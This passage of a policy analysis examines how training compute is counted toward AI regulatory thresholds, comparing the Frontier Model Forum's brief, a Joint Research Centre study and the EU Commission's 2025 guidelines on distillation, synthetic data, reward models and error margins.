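A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Building one can require generating and processing millions of answers. It is presumably a separate model under the Forum's definition, because the developer never trains the two as one. The safety filter is therefore harder to classify if the developer uses its scores to train the chat model. The filter then shapes the chat model's parameters, but the compute used to train the filter still isn't counted toward the chat model's total.

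Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to produce outputs specifically for the model in training, but not synthetic data that could equally train other models. For a teacher or reward model that no longer changes, they would count the operations needed to run it but not those that trained it. The student's total would therefore be 7 × 10^24 operations if the teacher wrote ordinary text, and 1.1 × 10^25 if the same computation went into "soft labels", the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token.

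### The distillation loophole

Casper and colleagues object to leaving the teacher out. They describe the Forum as a collaboration between major technology companies that "represents industry interests", and say its recommendations allow a "distillation loophole": a developer can train a model efficiently on a teacher's outputs without accounting for the teacher. (Their own work has ties to the other side of the debate. One of the three works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the other two hold fellowships it funds.)

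They propose instead to count all the computation the developer uses to develop the final system, including data preparation, teacher models and abandoned branches. They would exempt openly available resources unless the developer had released them shortly before, for instance within six months, because a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and leave its computation out of the count. The itemised accounts they propose would give the purpose, calculation and total for each activity.

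| What the count includes | Student's total | Over 10^25 (EU) | Over 10^26 (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only (the brief, read literally) | 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Adding synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Adding discarded branches | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Adding the teacher's training (Casper and colleagues) | 9.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Their summary of the brief is wrong on two points. They say the Forum excludes open resources, which the brief doesn't mention. They also say it counts only end-to-end training. The Forum actually uses end-to-end training to decide which parts form one model, then also counts the compute used to train those parts separately. Their main criticism is correct, though. The Forum's definition makes a teacher and its student separate models, and nothing in the brief adds the teacher's compute to the student's total.

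Their main example is weaker than they suggest. They say that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling the more powerful R1, and that the widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* confirms the distillation, from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", and its cost figure of $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments. But training the published R1 from its base model took only about 147,000 chip-hours, including data preparation. At the V3 report's price of $2 an hour, that is about $295,000, or 5% of V3's cost. The R1 model used for V3 may have been an earlier version with a different cost. The excluded research could be far more expensive, but DeepSeek gives no figure for it.

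The loophole matters less if the developer has to report the teacher, because the regulator then already knows about the company and its most capable model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos describe a more troubling case, in which a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only the student.

They propose two remedies. One is to regulate the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. The other is to lower the threshold for distilled models by as much as distillation reduces compute, which they put at up to tenfold. Either remedy would bring the example's student under the EU rules, but not under rules with a 10^26 threshold. The first looks more practical, because the regulator only has to know which teacher the developer used. The Commission has since chosen to count the original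 model's compute for distilled models, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog.

### Objections to counting everything

Developers say that they can't trace all this computation. An industry submission on the Commission's draft guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that the final training data is unlikely to include all of a synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute used to generate the included part is "technically infeasible". Erben and colleagues add that a developer may generate ten answers or a hundred to keep one, so two identical examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce.

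This is a good objection to measuring the compute used for each surviving example, but a developer can avoid the problem by counting the whole generation job, including the rejected answers. It ran the job on chips it owns or rents, so it should have the records. Compute is much harder to count for data from outside. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that hadn't disclosed their compute. Casper and colleagues would accept estimates for bought services and add a separate threshold for cost, since the developer at least knows what it paid.

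Double counting is a second difficulty. If DeepSeek's teacher was the published R1, which the company built on V3's base model, then adding all the computation that led to R1 to V3's total would count V3's pre-training twice. A developer can correct that by counting each run once. It is less clear what to do when one teacher has many students. Each student of the example's teacher would have a total above 8 × 10^25, even a tiny one that took 10^22 operations to train and was far less capable than the teacher.

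The compute needed to reach the student's performance without a teacher would be a fairer measure of capability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite results in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. If that held for the student in the example, its 7 × 10^24 operations would be equivalent to about 1.75 × 10^25, well above the Forum's figure and well below the total for everything upstream. Their tenfold saving would make it 7 × 10^25, but they base that partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily match its teacher. Nobody can calculate the right multiplier before training, so this measure would lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold.

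Engineers may also use a lesson from an abandoned branch of a run in every model they build afterwards, and no accounting rule can assign that lesson to a single model. Casper and colleagues concede that basic research will leave such grey areas. Their itemised reports wouldn't resolve them, but would let a regulator see which activities the developer had excluded and ask why.

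## What EU guidance took from the brief, and what followed

On 18 July 2025, the European Commission answered many of these questions in guidelines on how the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and several of its answers match the Forum's. Only one of the European documents acknowledges the brief, so most of the brief's influence has to be inferred from similar wording.

### From the brief to the guidelines

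In an annex on measurement in their Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues write that they build on the Forum's guidance. The study was one of six from a pool of 15 outside experts that the centre ran from September 2024 to June 2025. They call the guidance "a useful baseline that has industry support" but think it needs supplementing, because it doesn't fully deal with the word "cumulative" in the AI Act. Heim, one of the study's four authors, had already recommended the guidance in his 2024 paper with Koessler.

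In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a working document for consultation, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. It doesn't mention the Forum, but it tells developers to count all operations equally regardless of precision, and it presumes approximations "valid" if they change the result by less than 5%. Both rules and the word "valid" are in the brief. Two groups of engineers could easily arrive at equal counting separately. The 5% is harder to explain that way, because the number is arbitrary and the study has 20% in the corresponding place. The AI Office probably took the 5% figure from the brief, directly or through someone who had read it.

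The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dropped the 5%. It kept equal counting and both methods of calculation, and it added an exclusion for recomputation that the working document lacked. Its annex on compute doesn't cite the brief, but the introduction credits the Joint Research Centre's experts. The documents therefore link the brief to the study and the expert pool to the guidelines, but they don't prove that any particular rule passed from the brief to the guidelines. The study's measurement annex has no recomputation rule, for example, so the Commission may have got it from the brief, from a company's reply to the consultation, or from engineers' habit of leaving repeated calculations out of model utilisation.

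The study had a clearer influence on the guidelines. They set a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. The working document had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. For models without systemic risk, developers count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is almost word for word the study's main rule. The count for the 10^25 threshold is broader.

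### The rules side by side

Erben and colleagues count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The study applies this to Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers collected answers from a pool of models, had another model rate them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Anyone could reuse those answers and ratings to train a different model, so the study leaves out the compute used to produce them. It includes the compute used to calculate the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu assigned to each answer, because these are useless for any other model. The whole stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model, so the choice of what to count makes no practical difference to the total in this case.

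The Commission starts from a wider rule, under which developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then list exceptions.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum, May 2024 | Erben and colleagues, 2025 | European Commission, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Count all operations equally | Same | Same |
| Method | Formula or chip-days, depending on context | Report both and average them | Any method; the annex describes both |
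| Recomputation | Leave out | No rule in the measurement annex | Leave out |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | No detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% | 30% on the whole estimate |
| Discarded work | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out if it helped only through lessons learnt by humans |
| Merged models | Add up the parts if further joint training follows | Count a shared base once, then add each copy's own training | Include the training of all the combined weights |
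| Variants | Report the best one in a fixed period, such as six months | Differs on fixed periods but sets no rule | No rule in the compute annex |
| Synthetic data | No rule | Leave out if other models could use it | Count generation, including rejected samples, unless the data is public |
| Distillation teachers | No rule | Leave out training; count running the teacher for soft labels | Leave out training |
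| Reward models | No rule | Leave out training if the model no longer changes; count running it | Leave out training |

The Commission gives a better test for discarded work than the Forum did. The Forum excluded abandoned branches because their information is not "explicitly included" in the final model. The Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through what people learned from it, such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique. Under that test, the three losing runs in Olmo 3's learning-rate trials seem not to count. Excluding them would have been harder under the working document, which excluded test runs and tuning only if they came before the main pre-training run, because these trials came after it. But I'm not sure how the Commission's test applies when a program picks the winning setting and no human learns anything.

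The Commission is stricter than its experts about models assembled from existing ones. Erben and colleagues would count ten combined models of 10^25 operations each as 10^25, but the guidelines appear to require 10^26. The guidelines also cover models that a developer merges by averaging, with no further training, which the Forum's wording doesn't cover. For the base model with one copy trained on code and another on medicine, the natural reading of the guidelines gives 1.1 × 10^25, although they don't specify that a shared base counts only once.

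The Forum's proposal to report only the best variant every six months has no equivalent in the compute annex. In April the AI Office had instead suggested treating all versions that a developer makes from one large pre-training run as the same model, unless a modification took more than about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The developer would update its documentation for each version, and a new version might need a new risk assessment. A virology variant could therefore need an assessment even if a general assistant from the same run scored better overall.

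### Synthetic data and distillation

The EU guidance's biggest addition to the brief concerns synthetic data. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the developer has to count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data it threw away. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. This largely answers the industry complaint about having to isolate the compute used to generate the examples that were kept.

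The Commission's own experts, Erben and colleagues, recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out of the compute count, partly because a developer that generates data itself would otherwise have a higher count than one that buys the same data. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports including it, and the Commission followed the recital.

For distillation, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. The student in the earlier example therefore counts 7 × 10^24 operations for its own training and 4 × 10^24 for its private data, a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The rule on rejected samples can determine whether such a model exceeds the threshold. If the developer had kept one sample in ten and counted only those, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24, below the threshold.

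The Commission did not close the distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues described, because the annex expressly excludes compute used to train the teacher model from the count towards 10^25 FLOP. Technology's Legal Edge gives a different impression when it explains that smaller variants of a larger model still count as general-purpose AI if the larger one met the test. That rule concerns whether the Act's basic duties apply, not how training compute is counted.

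The exemption for public data gives developers another way to stay under the threshold. The Commission exempts such data because developers may be unable to tell it from other content on the internet. But if the student's developer published its own dataset, the count would fall from 1.1 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^24 without any change to the model. Competitors could then use the data too, which would discourage a company from publishing it unless it already planned to. Casper and colleagues would still count resources that the developer had released only shortly before, but the guidelines have no such condition.

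The guidelines also exclude the training of reward models and of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would count a helper model's training if the helper and the main model improve each other as they learn, which seems to be true of many value functions. However, the Commission's general rule presumably includes the attempts that a model generates in reinforcement learning, which the brief doesn't address. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models among the methods that regulation often fails to account for. The EU now covers private synthetic data fairly well, but distillation and reward models only in part.

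### The 30% margin

Developers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Unlike the Forum's 5%, this margin covers the whole estimate. The Commission allows it because precise figures can be hard to get, for instance when a developer estimates compute before training is complete.

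Most of the smaller disputes about arithmetic fall within the guidelines' 30% error margin. For example, the 6PD formula omits attention, which added at most 13% to the compute in the 100-billion-parameter example. The guidelines also include utilisation in the hardware formula, which removes the brief's worst ambiguity. A developer could no longer defend leaving utilisation out and reporting 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used 9.0 × 10^24.

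Near the threshold, though, the margin is generous. Suppose a developer believes its true total is 1.1 × 10^25, but a rough method gives 8.5 × 10^24. The true figure is within 30% of the rough one, so on a literal reading the developer could report the rough one and stay below the threshold. The same could happen with any true total up to almost 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission would presumably object, since it meant the margin for honest uncertainty, but the annex has no rule for a developer whose range of error includes the threshold.

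A footnote in the annex also appears to contain a mistake. It gives 6PD as suitable for dense models whose parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of their context length in tokens. A model with a billion parameters would meet that condition even with a context of a billion tokens, where attention would account for nearly all the arithmetic. The footnote should compare a twelfth of the context length with the model's width instead.

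The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that counts compute differently takes a risk.

### American law and developers' own figures

There seems to be no comparable evidence that the brief influenced rules in the United States. Executive Order 14110 came out before the brief, so its equal treatment of integer and floating-point operations, which California and New York copied, can't have come from it. The two states' definitions have no rule on recomputation, abandoned branches or tolerance, and the export rule's exclusion for data collection isn't in the brief.

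There is also little evidence that developers publish totals calculated by the Forum's rules. Erben and colleagues write that it is unusual for developers to report training compute, and that those who do often don't comment on their method. The technical reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3 give chip-hours, which readers have to convert into operations themselves. Developers presumably keep better figures internally, given what the chips cost. The AI Act requires them to send the Commission an estimate and explain how they made it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, but the public may not see either.

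### The Forum's later briefs

The Forum has since become less favorable to compute thresholds. In 2024 it called compute a "useful proxy" for capabilities until something better matured. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) describes compute thresholds as "at best used as an initial filter". The Forum's reasons are that thresholds can miss small models, since better algorithms may let developers build dangerous systems with less compute than expected, and can overwhelm evaluators with large models that are harmless.

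In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum applied this to biology in a brief called *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. The Forum judged capability thresholds a better proxy for risk than compute, because compute measures only the processing power that went into a model, not whether the model can, say, design a new pathogen. The brief sets out the biological thresholds of six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies base these thresholds on how much a model could help someone trying to make a weapon, rather than on a number of operations.

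The Forum changed its emphasis more than its position, since it had preferred capability thresholds from the start. Neither brief cites or revises the seven counting rules. Both describe compute as relatively straightforward to measure. It is easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe, but this description understates the difficulties that made the measurement brief necessary.

### The EU threshold in December 2026

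The European threshold still appears to be 10^25, which artificialintelligenceact.eu gave in August 2026 as the point at which developers must notify the Commission. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the changes respond to problems such as missing standards and postpone deadlines for high-risk AI systems.

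The counting rules don't seem to have changed either. In May 2026, the official web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the July 2025 version. By October the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, so a formal standard for measuring compute probably won't come soon.

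On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a wrong count of training compute could now be expensive. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

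Erben and colleagues had advised raising the threshold to 10^26 operations. They thought 10^25 would take in too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also suggested reviewing it twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute.

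The case for raising the threshold to 10^26 depends on how many models exceed it and how many exceed 10^25. Nobody outside the companies can say very precisely, because so few developers publish their compute totals. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007, too widely to show whether the AI Office could cope with the number of models. Raising the threshold would also make the distillation loophole matter more. The student model's total of 9.4 × 10^25 operations would fall below 10^26 even if its developer had to count all upstream compute.
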